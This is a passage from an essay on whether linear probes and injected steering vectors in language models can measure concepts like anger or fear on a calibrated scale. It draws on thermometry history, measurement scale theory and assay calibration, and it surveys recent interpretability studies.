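### Measurement stability

In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Indrė Žliobaitė, a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, describes the problem for learned measurement functions in general, meaning trained models whose outputs people treat as values of some quantity. The maker of a mercury thermometer chooses the physical effect that turns heat into a reading. With a learned function, the training data and procedure determine the rule that turns inputs into readings, and many different rules may fit the data equally well.

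Žliobaitė therefore proposes comparing all the functions that could legitimately have come out of the same training process, for instance after retraining on new data or with different sensors. The measurement is stable if any two of them, m₁ and m₂, agree on every observation o in every context c where the quantity keeps its meaning. In slightly simplified notation:

m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

The sign ≈ allows for a change of unit, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit. The two anger probes fail this test because they order the complaint and the rant differently.

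The usual checks on a model can't guarantee stability because they involve only one model at a time. Suppose one learned thermometer reads 2 degrees too high on cold days and 2 degrees too low on hot days, and another does the reverse. Their average squared errors on new data are identical, so they generalise equally well. They can also be equally well calibrated, since each could correctly report a typical error of 2 degrees. Yet they differ by 4 degrees on every cold or hot day. A robustness test would not necessarily reveal this disagreement, because it measures how one model responds to changes in its input, while a stability test compares different models on the same input.

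Žliobaitė's case study uses a public record of air-quality readings. Two linear models inferred the air temperature from absolute humidity, relative humidity and two chemical sensors. Model A used the sensors for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and model B used those for hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. Žliobaitė trained both models on the first 60 percent of the record, skipped the next 20 percent and tested them on the last 20 percent. The models had similar errors, calibration and sensitivity to added noise, but the difference between their predictions varied systematically with the true temperature.

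The study uses one dataset and two models, which were deliberately given different sensors. Air temperature is also a well-defined quantity, as Žliobaitė acknowledges, and the record includes its measured value, which shows where each model goes wrong. The study is good evidence that standard checks can miss a disagreement between instruments, but it doesn't show that disagreeing instruments have no common quantity to measure. To argue that, sceptics rely on the fact that nobody has an instrument that measures anger as a thermometer measures temperature.

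### What "twice as much" requires

Even if all anger probes ordered texts identically, that wouldn't be enough to say that one text contains twice as much anger as another. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales in 1946 by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing information. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives his types, of which three matter here:

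| Scale | Changes that preserve the information | Example | Claim it supports about anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Mohs hardness of minerals | Text A is angrier than text B |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Celsius | A exceeds B by twice as much as B exceeds C |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Kelvin, mass | A contains twice as much anger as B |

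"Twice as much" only makes sense on a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a zero that means none of the quantity. An object at 60 °C isn't twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because in kelvins, which start from absolute zero, the two are at about 333 and 303, and the first is only about 10 percent higher.

Yes-or-no labels can't establish even an interval scale. If three texts score 1, 2 and 3, the steps between them are equal. The squared scores, 1, 4 and 9, keep the same order and fit the labels just as well, but the steps between them are 3 and 5.

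Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether attributes such as intelligence are quantities. Joel Michell objects that his fellow psychologists assume they are without seriously testing the assumption. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that psychologists' statistical models of test answers make predictions that can fail. Another test, conjoint measurement, varies two factors together and can build an interval scale from the order of the results alone. A researcher could vary how serious an offence is and how deliberate it was, then check whether a more serious offence raises an anger probe's score at every level of deliberateness. If this and some stronger conditions hold, both factors have interval scales. But two probes could each pass and still produce different scales.

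### Validity, and a measurement theory for AI

In psychology, a construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that researchers can't observe directly, so they infer it from answers or behaviour. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of that construct. This evidence includes whether different tests of the same construct agree, and whether the score stays the same when only a related attribute changes. Klein uses edited reviews to examine the second.

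Under Borsboom's stricter definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and variations in that attribute cause variations in the result. A sceptic about probes doubts that the attribute exists. The physicist Percy Bridgman offered a way around such doubts in 1927 by identifying a concept with the operations for measuring it. Length measured by ruler and length measured by light pulse would then be two concepts, and the two anger probes would measure "anger-1" and "anger-2". The probes would no longer contradict each other, but calling either one inaccurate or trying to improve it would make no sense.

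Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, asks researchers to state four things for every measurement of an AI system: what they are measuring, which numbers represent it, how it maps to those numbers, and which changes of scale preserve the meaning. For an anger probe, the first three might be a set of emails, the real numbers and the formula w·h + b. The fourth is the scale type, and a probe's builder usually has no evidence for anything beyond an ordinal scale. Among Perrier's own examples, leaderboard ranks are ordinal and energy use is a ratio scale, but the only interval scale is a hypothetical capability score.

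Perrier's proposal adopts an approach it calls methodological realism, which is to assume that AI systems have stable hidden attributes, build measures of them, and treat consistent, predictive results as evidence that the attributes are real. The proposal is an outline with no worked example, but scientists did something similar in thermometry and succeeded.

### How thermometers got their scale

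Early thermometer makers had no independent standard either. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book of that name by the philosopher Hasok Chang, quotes Edmond Halley's complaint in 1693 that each workman kept his own standard without reference to anyone else's. Freezing and boiling water later gave makers two shared points, but thermometers with different liquids disagreed in between. The NYU notes give these readings in degrees Celsius:

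| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Finding out which liquid expands evenly with temperature requires already knowing the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. The anger probes have the same problem, since they agree on the clear cases but differ on the intermediate ones.

In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to find the most accurate thermometer liquid by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions. On a scale where water boils at 80, one of his mixtures should have been at 40. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so De Luc preferred mercury. But his calculation assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, and John Dalton later rejected that assumption. Using the Tylenol series to set equal steps of fear would similarly require assuming that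 each extra 1,000 milligrams adds the same amount of fear.

In the 1840s, Victor Regnault tested thermometers without relying on a theory of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, a condition he called comparability. Mercury thermometers did not meet it. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354.0 and one made of crystal read 360.5. Air thermometers agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340, even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities. These results ruled out mercury as a standard for high temperatures, though they did not prove that air expands evenly.

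Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration. Scientists use an imperfect method to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the original. Isaac (2019) gives an example in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*. Caves feel warmer in winter than in summer, but thermoscopes, early instruments that showed hotter and colder without numbers, showed that they are actually colder in winter. People had first trusted thermoscopes because they roughly matched bodily sensation, and then used them to correct it.

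Chang judges such progress by virtues like consistency and precision, and doesn't claim that it brings a scale closer to the truth. Isaac goes further, arguing that when methods with different assumptions converge, their agreement requires something stable in the world. For example, physicists obtained nearly the same value for Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance, from the jiggling of particles in a fluid and from the charge of the electron. On either view, the sceptics' demand for an independent standard would have ruled out measuring temperature as well.

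### The same test for probes

Regnault's test is easy to adapt to probes. Researchers could train many anger probes on one model, using different writers, wordings and labellers, calibrate each probe at the same two reference points, and then compare the readings for intermediate texts.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, ran a related experiment on probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that a prompt belongs to a test. Each probe direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each framing and paired them in all 36 combinations around identical tasks. Directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs.

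The choice of framing also changed the conclusions. Researchers commonly report how well such a direction separates test prompts from ordinary ones, and compare this figure between models. For four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between this figure and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 over the 36 pairs of framings. The choice of model accounted for 0.8 percent of the variance in the figure.

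These probes fail badly by Regnault's standard. But unrelated directions in so many dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so a cosine of 0.37 means the framings have something in common. Noël estimates that averaging over more and more framings would raise the reliability of comparisons between models from 0.018 toward 0.541, out of a maximum of 1, while adding tasks would raise it only to 0.021. Averaging over framings could therefore be a first step of iteration, though almost half the variance would still be unrelated to lasting differences between models.

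Isaac's kind of evidence would come from methods that work differently, such as probing, steering and observing behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues found some agreement between probing and steering in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found less agreement when it removed directions for capitulation, a model's tendency to abandon its answer, from the activations. Removing directions with AUROCs of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, while removing one with an AUROC of 0.778 reduced changes of answer by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions give only a hint that better probes agree more with interventions.

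High accuracy alone doesn't show that the quantity is an important part of the model's representation. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports a simulation in which a linear probe recovered two numbers that determined the input to a network with random, untrained weights. With about 100 features, the recovery was nearly perfect. Such a probe may be adequate for measuring how angry an email is, but not for measuring how strongly the model represents anger, and the probe's score doesn't show which of the two it tracks.

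### Where the parallel fails

Thermometer makers had two advantages that probe builders lack. The first was a set of stable reference points, such as the freezing point of water. Prompts are less dependable, and some conversations reverse which statements a factuality probe scores as true. The second was that physicists could correct the temperature scale using laws that relate temperature to pressure, volume and heat. No comparable law relates the amount of anger in a model to other quantities that researchers can measure.

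Agreement among probes is also weaker evidence than agreement among temperature standards. When the potter Josiah Wedgwood proposed measuring the heat of kilns by the shrinkage of clay, his critics favoured other standards. Chang considers those standards as poorly established as Wedgwood's and sees their agreement with one another as their main strength. But they relied on different physical processes, such as the expansion of air and the time an object takes to cool. Probes on the same model read the same activations, and often share training texts or use labels from similar language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that measurements with a common bias can converge on a wrong value.

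Anger may also be several quantities under one name. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt use the term "Ballung concepts" for ideas such as poverty and social exclusion, which have too many aspects to fit on one scale without losing some of their meaning. If anger is like this, the icy complaint could be more hostile and the rant more agitated. Better training might then produce a consistent probe for hostility and another for agitation, and the two would still rank the texts differently. Chang raises the same possibility for thermometers when he asks what would have followed if several types had each passed Regnault's test but disagreed. For anger, researchers would have to report hostility and agitation separately or choose how much weight to give each.

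## Whether any input contains a known amount of a concept

A reference input for a fear or anger probe would need two properties that a cortisol calibrator has. It would have to contain the concept itself rather than something that often accompanies it, and researchers would have to set how much of it the input contains without using the probe. The three candidates are prompts that contain a number, texts that people or models have rated, and activations to which researchers have added a vector of known length.

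### Prompts that contain a number

The dose in a Tylenol prompt is an exact number of milligrams, but its link to fear is an assumption. Sofroniew and colleagues chose numbers that should change how strongly a human would react, but they assumed that reaction rather than measuring it.

The scores can't show how much fear each dose adds, because we know neither how fear depends on the dose nor how the score depends on fear. Suppose, as before, that the scores for four doses are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05. At least two explanations fit these scores perfectly.

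| Dose (mg) | Score | Fear, if it is proportional to the dose | Fear, if the score is proportional to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 2 | 2 |
| 4,000 | 0.04 | 4 | 4 |
| 8,000 | 0.05 | 8 | 5 |

Either fear doubles at the last step and the probe is near its plateau, or the probe is accurate and fear levels off because 4,000 milligrams was already alarming. Testing more doses would give a smoother curve but wouldn't show which explanation is right. The true amount of fear at 1,000 milligrams might even be zero, since that is an ordinary dose.

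As the dose rises, the situation also becomes more dangerous, a reply becomes more urgent, and the user is more likely to be confused or in despair. A probe that tracked urgency would therefore produce a similar curve. Researchers could separate some of these factors by varying them independently. For example, they could include prompts from someone who has taken slightly too much every day for years, which is dangerous but not very urgent, and from someone with two minutes left to submit a form. These controls would narrow down what the probe responds to, but they wouldn't assign an amount of fear to any prompt.

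### Texts rated by people

Psychologists often describe emotions on three scales: valence (how pleasant the emotion is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how much in control the person feels). *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) describes two ways of obtaining ratings on these scales. In the older method, people mark a nine-point scale illustrated with pictograms. The other method, best-worst scaling, produced ratings for a lexicon of 20,000 words. Annotators see four words at a time and pick the ones that fit the scale best and worst. Each answer determines five of the six pairwise comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two words unknown.

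The simplest way to turn these answers into a value is to take the share of sets in which annotators ranked a word highest and subtract the share in which they ranked it lowest. If "furious" appears in eight sets, and annotators pick it as the most intense word in five and the least intense in one, its value is 5/8 − 1/8 = 0.5. Rescaling values from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1 makes this 0.75.

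That number is the word's standing relative to the other words in the lexicon. A word that came out worst every time gets a value of 0, but it may still convey some intensity. Adding a thousand very calm words to the lexicon would raise most of the existing values without changing the words' meanings.

Studies also differ in where they put zero. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) uses a range of −1 to 1 for valence and 0 to 1 for arousal, so moderate arousal is 0.5. Other studies use −1 to 1 for both, which makes moderate arousal 0. Switching between the ranges barely changed the emotions' positions relative to one another, so either range works for comparing emotions. But the choice does affect ratios. Maximum arousal is twice moderate arousal on the 0 to 1 scale, while the ratio is undefined on the −1 to 1 scale because moderate arousal is 0.

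A model's agreement with such ratings can come partly from its vocabulary. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared emotion representations in language models with human ratings, published in 1977, of 45 emotions. The embedding table, which holds each token's list of numbers before any layer processes it, already correlated with the valence ratings at 0.44 to 0.54. Ratings of single words are therefore a weak substitute for ratings of whole texts, in which "furious" may appear in a denial or a joke.

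Raters of whole texts disagree, and an average can hide this. If half of them rate the icy complaint from the anger example 2 and the other half rate it 8, its average is 5, the same as for a text that everyone rates 5. More raters would make the average more precise, but the two groups may mean different things by "anger". Anyone who assigns values this way should report the spread of the ratings along with the average.

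Rated texts are still the best candidate if the aim is to estimate how angry readers would find a text, because the average rating is then the quantity being estimated. Researchers can choose the readers, collect the ratings without using the probe, and measure the probe's error on new texts. But readers can't see activations, so their ratings don't establish how strongly the model represents anger.

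### Texts rated or written by models

Models are cheaper raters than people but can be unreliable. Klein had two language models judge whether each edit to a text changed only the intended attribute, and their agreement was poor to moderate. Both accepted only 41 percent of the edits to restaurant reviews, which people had written for this purpose. In a pilot on product reviews, the judges missed real changes in the attribute, so Klein checked those with a word list. The judges answered mostly yes-or-no questions, and assigning amounts is presumably harder.

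A model's ratings of separate concepts can also be correlated. Martorell and Bianchi asked models to rate their own states, such as wellbeing and interest, and compared the ratings with probe scores. Ratings of different states had an average correlation of 0.23, while probe scores for the same states had a correlation of −0.10 or 0.02, depending on which of two positions was probed. Psychologists find a similar pattern in people, called the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every rating. If the wellbeing ratings were used as reference values, they might partly reflect interest.

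The most serious problem is circularity when the model under study writes or rates its own reference inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories used to derive its emotion vectors, so they reflect what the model associates with each emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues checked ten stories for each of 30 emotions, or 300 of the 205,200. Using the model's own stories is a reasonable way to find a direction for its concept of fear, but not to assign an amount of fear to each story.

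Suppose a model responds to mild irritation as it does to rage. When asked for a story with an anger level of 8 out of 10, it writes one that expresses only mild irritation. The story produces the activation that this model has for strong anger, so the probe returns the expected 8. The calibration looks perfect, although human readers would give the story a 3. Human ratings would reveal the error, but ratings from another language model might not, because models learn from much of the same text.

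### Injection at the probe's own layer

With injection, nobody has to rate anything. Researchers take a vector v, multiply it by a chosen strength α and add it to the activation h, so they know exactly how much they have added. This resembles spiking a blood sample. But if the probe reads the same layer, arithmetic alone guarantees the result:

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

In the anger example, the new text has the activation (2, 1, 3) and scores 1 with w = (2, 1, 1) and b = −7. If v = w, then w·v = 6. Injecting v with α = 1 gives the activation (4, 2, 4) and a score of 7, and α = 2 gives (6, 3, 5) and a score of 13. Each unit of α adds 6 to the score, so dividing the rise in the score by 6 recovers every dose exactly.

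A meaningless probe passes this test just as well. With w = (0, 0, 1), which uses only the third entry, w·v is 1 and the score rises by exactly 1 per unit. Any probe that isn't at right angles to v will pass, even if the model is untrained or v is random. A spike recovery test in an immunoassay can fail because the added hormone has to bind to the antibody. Here the injection changes the score directly, without passing through any part of the model, so perfect recovery is no evidence that the probe measures anger.

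### Readings after normalisation and at later layers

Recovery is no longer guaranteed if the probe reads the activation after Norm, the rescaling step at the entrance to attention and the MLP. Let h have a length of 10 and lie at right angles to v, which has a length of 1, and let the probe read along v. To keep the numbers simple, let Norm rescale every activation to length 1. By Pythagoras, the activation after injection has length √(100 + α²), so the reading is

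α / √(100 + α²)

| Injected amount α | Reading before Norm | Reading after Norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.97 |

Doubling the injection from 10 to 20 raises the reading only from 0.71 to 0.89, and no injection can raise it above 1. Near this plateau, back-calculation is as unreliable as in an immunoassay. Changing the reading from 0.97 to 0.98 raises the estimate from about 40 to about 49. The curve also depends on the text. If h had a length of 20, an injection of 10 would give a reading of 0.45, which the table converts to 5. Because the estimate of a known dose can be wrong, a probe can fail this test.

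The plateau appears because an injection turns the activation toward v and lengthens it, and Norm removes the extra length. In the example, an injection of 10 turns the activation by 45 degrees and one of 20 turns it by 63 degrees, out of a possible 90. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separated the two effects by comparing ordinary injection with a version that turns the activation equally far but restores its length. Ordinary injection lengthened the activations mildly at low and moderate strengths and more at high ones.

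This curve still follows from geometry and not from anything the model has learned. A reading at a later layer brings in the model's own computation, but part of it remains guaranteed, because each layer adds to the residual stream and the injected vector stays in the sum. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the final activation as h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is the part of the injection's effect that αv doesn't capture. The same split applies at the layers in between, so a later probe scores

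w·h + α(w·v) + w·R(α)

with h now standing for the activation that this later layer would have had without the injection. The middle term is the same arithmetic as before. Only w·R(α) depends on how the model processed the injection, so researchers should subtract α(w·v) before concluding that the model responded to the dose. Because Norm limits what each layer receives, R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes. At high doses, the guaranteed term therefore dominates the raw score, unless w and v are at right angles.

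Taimeskhanov and colleagues also tested how injection affects the output of eleven language models. As the injection strength increased, the share of replies that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, much like the logistic curve of an immunoassay. But injection also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. For small injections, this damage grew with the square of the strength. At very high strengths, the output no longer depended on the prompt. Injected references should therefore be as weak as possible.

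### Stating the size of an injection

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, state the size of an injection relative to the model's own activations. They scale v to length 1 and add

α · r · v

where r is the median length of the activations at that layer, taken over the tokens of nine sample sentences. A strength of 1 therefore adds a vector as long as a typical activation, and a strength of 4 adds one four times as long. Sofroniew and colleagues use the average length over a large dataset instead.

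*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) leaves each concept's vector at its original length, and a strength of 4 means adding four times that vector. The vectors have a mean length of 4,664 and a standard deviation of 982. At strength 4, the added vector therefore has a length of about 14,700 for a concept one standard deviation below the mean and about 22,600 for one a standard deviation above it.

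The length of a concept's vector is not a natural unit for the concept either. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) measured the vectors for 171 emotions and found that more pleasant emotions tended to have longer vectors (r = 0.41). "Playful", "kind" and "hysterical" were among the longest, and "upset" and "bitter" were among the shortest. The study interprets length as scale rather than intensity, so adding one "kind" vector doesn't add one unit of kindness.

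Scaling an injected vector relative to activation length makes the injection reproducible, but injections of equal relative size can have very different effects. Rubin and colleagues gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model, nine numbered sentences, injected a vector into one of them, and asked the model which sentence they had altered. At a strength of 4, the model identified the right sentence 89.6 percent of the time when they injected the vector at layer 0 and 37.7 percent of the time at layer 6. They caution that scaling to activation length doesn't ensure comparable disruption at different stages of training.

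They also trained a probe to find the altered sentence from the activation at the end of the prompt, 24 layers after the injection. It was right 99.1 percent of the time in the trained model and 37.2 percent of the time in the same network before any training, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing. A probe at a later layer can thus detect an injection in a network that has learned no concepts, so an untrained network is a useful control for injected references.

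### Injected and natural activations

Researchers can also compare the size of an injection with the change that a real text produces. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) does this for two simple tasks. Each prompt contains ten worked examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. A second version has the translations shuffled so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. The natural change is the difference between the two versions' activations at the last token.

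They then injected a vector for the task into the shuffled version, at a strength they had chosen because it worked well. In the table, an effect of 100 percent equals the gain from replacing the last token's activation, at the chosen layer and every later layer, with the one from the correct prompt.

| | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of the natural change | 2.74 | 0.78 |
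| Length of the injected vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Effect at that length | 54% | 82% |
| Effect when shortened to the natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change, and vectors of natural length had almost no effect. Chemists choose calibrators that span the range of their samples, but on a response curve made with these injections, a typical natural change would fall in the bottom 1 to 4 percent, where the effect is too small to measure well. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, and neither task involved an emotion.

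Replacing only the chosen layer's activation with the one from the correct prompt also had almost no effect (1.4 and −1.5 percent). The natural signal may lie in several layers or tokens, in which case no vector at a single point could reproduce it. The effect of the injected vector wasn't always specific to the task. In Llama, other vectors of the same length had little or negative effect. In Qwen, three of the four comparison vectors had effects of 61 to 67 percent, more than the task vector.

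In the same study, an injected value did behave like a natural one. Shih and colleagues trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each. They then changed one part of that state inside the model by adding the average difference between the activations for the two states, leaving the text unchanged. The model's next step followed from the altered state in 80 percent of cases in one version of the task and 91 percent in another, compared with about 2 percent for control edits. But the training task defined the states and the rule for updating them, and this part of the state had only two possible values, whereas no comparable rule defines what a model should do with twice as much fear.

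Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that an injected activation almost surely matches no activation that any text can produce. Calibration doesn't require an exact match, and the proof doesn't establish how close an activation produced by text can come to the injected one.

Moving activations along a curved path can keep them closer to natural ones. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and moved the activations from one answer toward another. Along a straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, while along a curved surface fitted to natural activations, it passed through the days in order. A graded series for fear might need a similar path, but to fit one, researchers would need texts with graded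 amounts of fear and some way to assign those amounts, such as ratings.

### Injected and written gratitude

*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026) compared an injected emotion with the same emotion induced by text. Llama 3.1 8B answered questionnaires in the role of 100 real survey participants. In one condition, the model first wrote about a time when the person felt grateful or, for comparison, about a morning routine. In the other, Fan instead injected a gratitude vector derived from texts that people had written for the same two tasks. A second experiment tested lack of control in the same way, using a time when the person was in control as the comparison. The table gives the mean answers on seven-point scales.

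| Condition | Gratitude | Sense of control |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about the comparison event | 3.75 | 4.53 |
| Wrote about gratitude or lack of control | 4.85 | 3.90 |
| No writing, no injection | 3.85 | 4.25 |
| Injection of 1.8 | 3.97 | 3.14 |
| Injection of 2.5 | 4.55 | 2.92 |
| Injection of 3.2 | 5.72 | 2.86 |
| Injection of 3.9 | 6.19 | 2.39 |

In both series, the response changed steadily with injection strength, as it should in a calibration series. But the same strength doesn't correspond to the same amount of text-induced emotion in both. For gratitude, the weakest injection had less effect than writing did, and interpolation puts the match at a strength of about 2.7. For lack of control, even the weakest injection had more effect than writing.

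Fan's questionnaires also allow a rough check of commutability, which requires a reference to behave like a real sample on two different measures. The second measure for gratitude was elevation, a feeling of being uplifted. Writing about gratitude instead of the morning routine raised gratitude by 1.10 points and elevation by 0.58. By interpolation, an injection of 2.7 would raise gratitude by about 1.0 and elevation by about 1.3, compared with no injection. The injection thus raises gratitude about as much as the writing does, but raises elevation about twice as much. If the injections were used as calibrators, the same piece of writing would contain 2.7 units of gratitude as measured by the gratitude questionnaire, but about 1.8 as measured by the elevation questionnaire.

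The mismatch was smaller for lack of control, where the second measure was fatigue. Writing lowered the sense of control by 0.63 and raised fatigue by 0.43, while the weakest injection changed them by 1.11 and 0.94. But some of the fatigue questions are about recalling and describing an event, which the model hadn't done before the injection runs.

The vector also mixes the emotion with the topic and wording, because Fan averaged the activations over the instructions as well as the writing. Word counts alone separated the gratitude texts from the morning routines without error. The study also measured answers rather than probe scores. A stricter test for probes would check whether a single injected dose of emotion matches written emotion on both a questionnaire and a probe at a later layer.

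### What else the probe responds to

Grading the model's replies might seem a good way to assign values to injected references, but a probe and a reply can depend on different parts of the model. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which internal features contribute to a probe score and which contribute to the next token. A feature in this sense is a unit that responds to a particular kind of content. They obtained the features by replacing the model's MLPs with an approximation in which only a few units are active at a time. Then they switched off groups of features and measured both outcomes. These are the results for a toxicity probe on Gemma-2-2B:

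| Features switched off | Probe score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Those that contribute only to the probe score | 41.3 | 0% |
| Those that contribute only to the next token | 101.8 | 100% |
| Those that contribute to both | 36.5 | 38% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the features behind a probe score mostly differ from those that drive generation. But switching off the features shared by both lowered the score slightly more than switching off those that affect only the score. For truthfulness, the separation was weaker, and the shared features accounted for most of the score. Even so, an injection that makes a model's replies twice as toxic doesn't necessarily double the content that a toxicity probe reads.

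The tracing also showed that the probes pick up more than their target concepts. The most informative feature for the sentiment probe was present in 87 of 100 cases and responded almost equally to positive and negative film reviews, so it probably detects the type of text rather than sentiment. Such a feature would shift the scores of all film reviews by a similar amount, which would distort comparisons between a review and an email but have little effect on comparisons between two reviews.

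Researchers can test probes on related concepts, much as laboratories test antibodies for cross-reactivity with related molecules. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested probes on each other's concepts in two small models. Binary probes were almost perfect on their own concept and no better than chance on the others. This is encouraging for largely unrelated concepts, such as scientific subject matter and positive sentiment. Fear and urgency would be a harder case because they often occur together.

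Klein's experiments with product reviews show that a probe can pick up an unrelated attribute from its training texts. First-person words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative reviews. Klein built training sets in which they appeared with negative sentiment 90 percent of the time. Adding or removing a first-person reference then moved the sentiment scores of equally accurate probes on Qwen2.5-7B by 11 to 22 percent of the gap between negative and positive reviews. Negation, which is more common in negative reviews, moved the scores by only 3 to 12 percent after the same kind of training.

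Changing only the intended concept doesn't reveal whether a probe also responds to other concepts. When people rewrote the opinion of service in restaurant reviews, the scores of the most accurate service probes moved by 84 to 119 percent of the gap between good and bad service. As a spike recovery, this would fall within the usual limits of 80 to 120 percent. But rewriting the opinion of food also moved the same probes' scores, by −10 to 89 percent of that gap.

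Klein reduced the probe's response to the nuisance by removing the nuisance's direction from the activations before training and choosing the probe that did best on texts where the concept and the nuisance disagreed. On Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the effect of gender on the score for surgeons and nurses from 22 to 3 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy. For the restaurant reviews, it cut the effect of food from 69 to 34 percent, so changing only the opinion of the food still moved the service score about a third of the way from bad to good.

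## Whether the response curve holds across contexts

Even a reference input with an agreed amount of anger would calibrate a probe only for the setting in which researchers measured the probe's response. They might fit a response curve to single emails, then use it on a long conversation, a doctor's shorthand or a prompt of a million tokens. The readings there are right only if the same amount of anger still produces the same score. Laboratories test this assumption by checking for parallelism and commutability. The evidence for probes in this section comes from four studies that moved a probe from one context to another, although none set out to calibrate amounts.

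### Offset, slope, sign and shape

Over a limited range, many response curves are close to a straight line, so the score in a context c is roughly

s = a_c + b_c·x

where x is the amount of the concept, a_c is the offset and b_c is the slope. Suppose researchers measure an offset a₀ and a slope b₀ in a reference context and use them to back-calculate amounts everywhere. In context c, the result is

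estimated amount = (a_c − a₀)/b₀ + (b_c/b₀)·x

A changed offset adds the same error to every estimate, and a changed slope multiplies every amount by the same factor. The slope can also change sign, and the curve can bend so that no straight line describes it. In the table, the reference context has an offset of 2 and a slope of 3.

| Context | Score | Estimate when x = 1 | Estimate when x = 2 | Estimate when x = 4 |
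|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 + 3x | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Offset raised | 5 + 3x | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Slope halved | 2 + 1.5x | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Sign reversed | 17 − 3x | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Shape changed | 5 + 3·log₂x | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the sign-reversed row, the offset also changes, which keeps the estimates plausible. With the original offset, the estimates would be negative and the user would notice. The bent curve gives correct estimates at 1 and 2, so a check with only those amounts would miss the problem.

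A change in offset doesn't affect a comparison between two texts in the same context, because the offset cancels out. A change in slope, without changing sign, alters the size of the difference but preserves the order. AUROC depends only on order, so a change in offset has no effect on it within one context. A lower slope reduces AUROC only because the scores also contain noise, which makes the two groups overlap more as the gap between them shrinks. A reversed sign pushes AUROC below 0.5.

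Offset and slope both follow from the activations. Suppose a text with amount x has the activation m_c + x·v_c, where m_c is the activation without the concept and v_c is the change per unit. The probe score is then

w·m_c + b + x·(w·v_c)

so the offset is w·m_c + b and the slope is w·v_c. In the anger example, w and v are both (2, 1, 1) and the slope is 6. If a new context turned v into (1, 2, −1), which is exactly as long, the slope would be 3. The vector has turned by 60 degrees, and the probe still reads along the old direction. At 90 degrees the slope would be zero, and beyond that it would be negative. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measures both parts of such a change, the angle and the relative length, for the truth vectors of several models when context is added to a statement.

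Many probing studies compare only two levels of a concept, such as true and false. Two levels are enough to find an offset, a slope and a sign, but a straight line fits any two points, so these studies can't test the shape of the response curve.

### Factuality scores that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found reversals of sign. Their main model was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions, with "yes" correct for half of them, and put each question to the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They read the activation at the answer itself, so they had a score for the right and the wrong answer to every question, whichever one the model would have chosen. They fitted the probe by logistic regression on generic questions,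 such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and summarised its scores as a margin:

margin = Σ [score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer]

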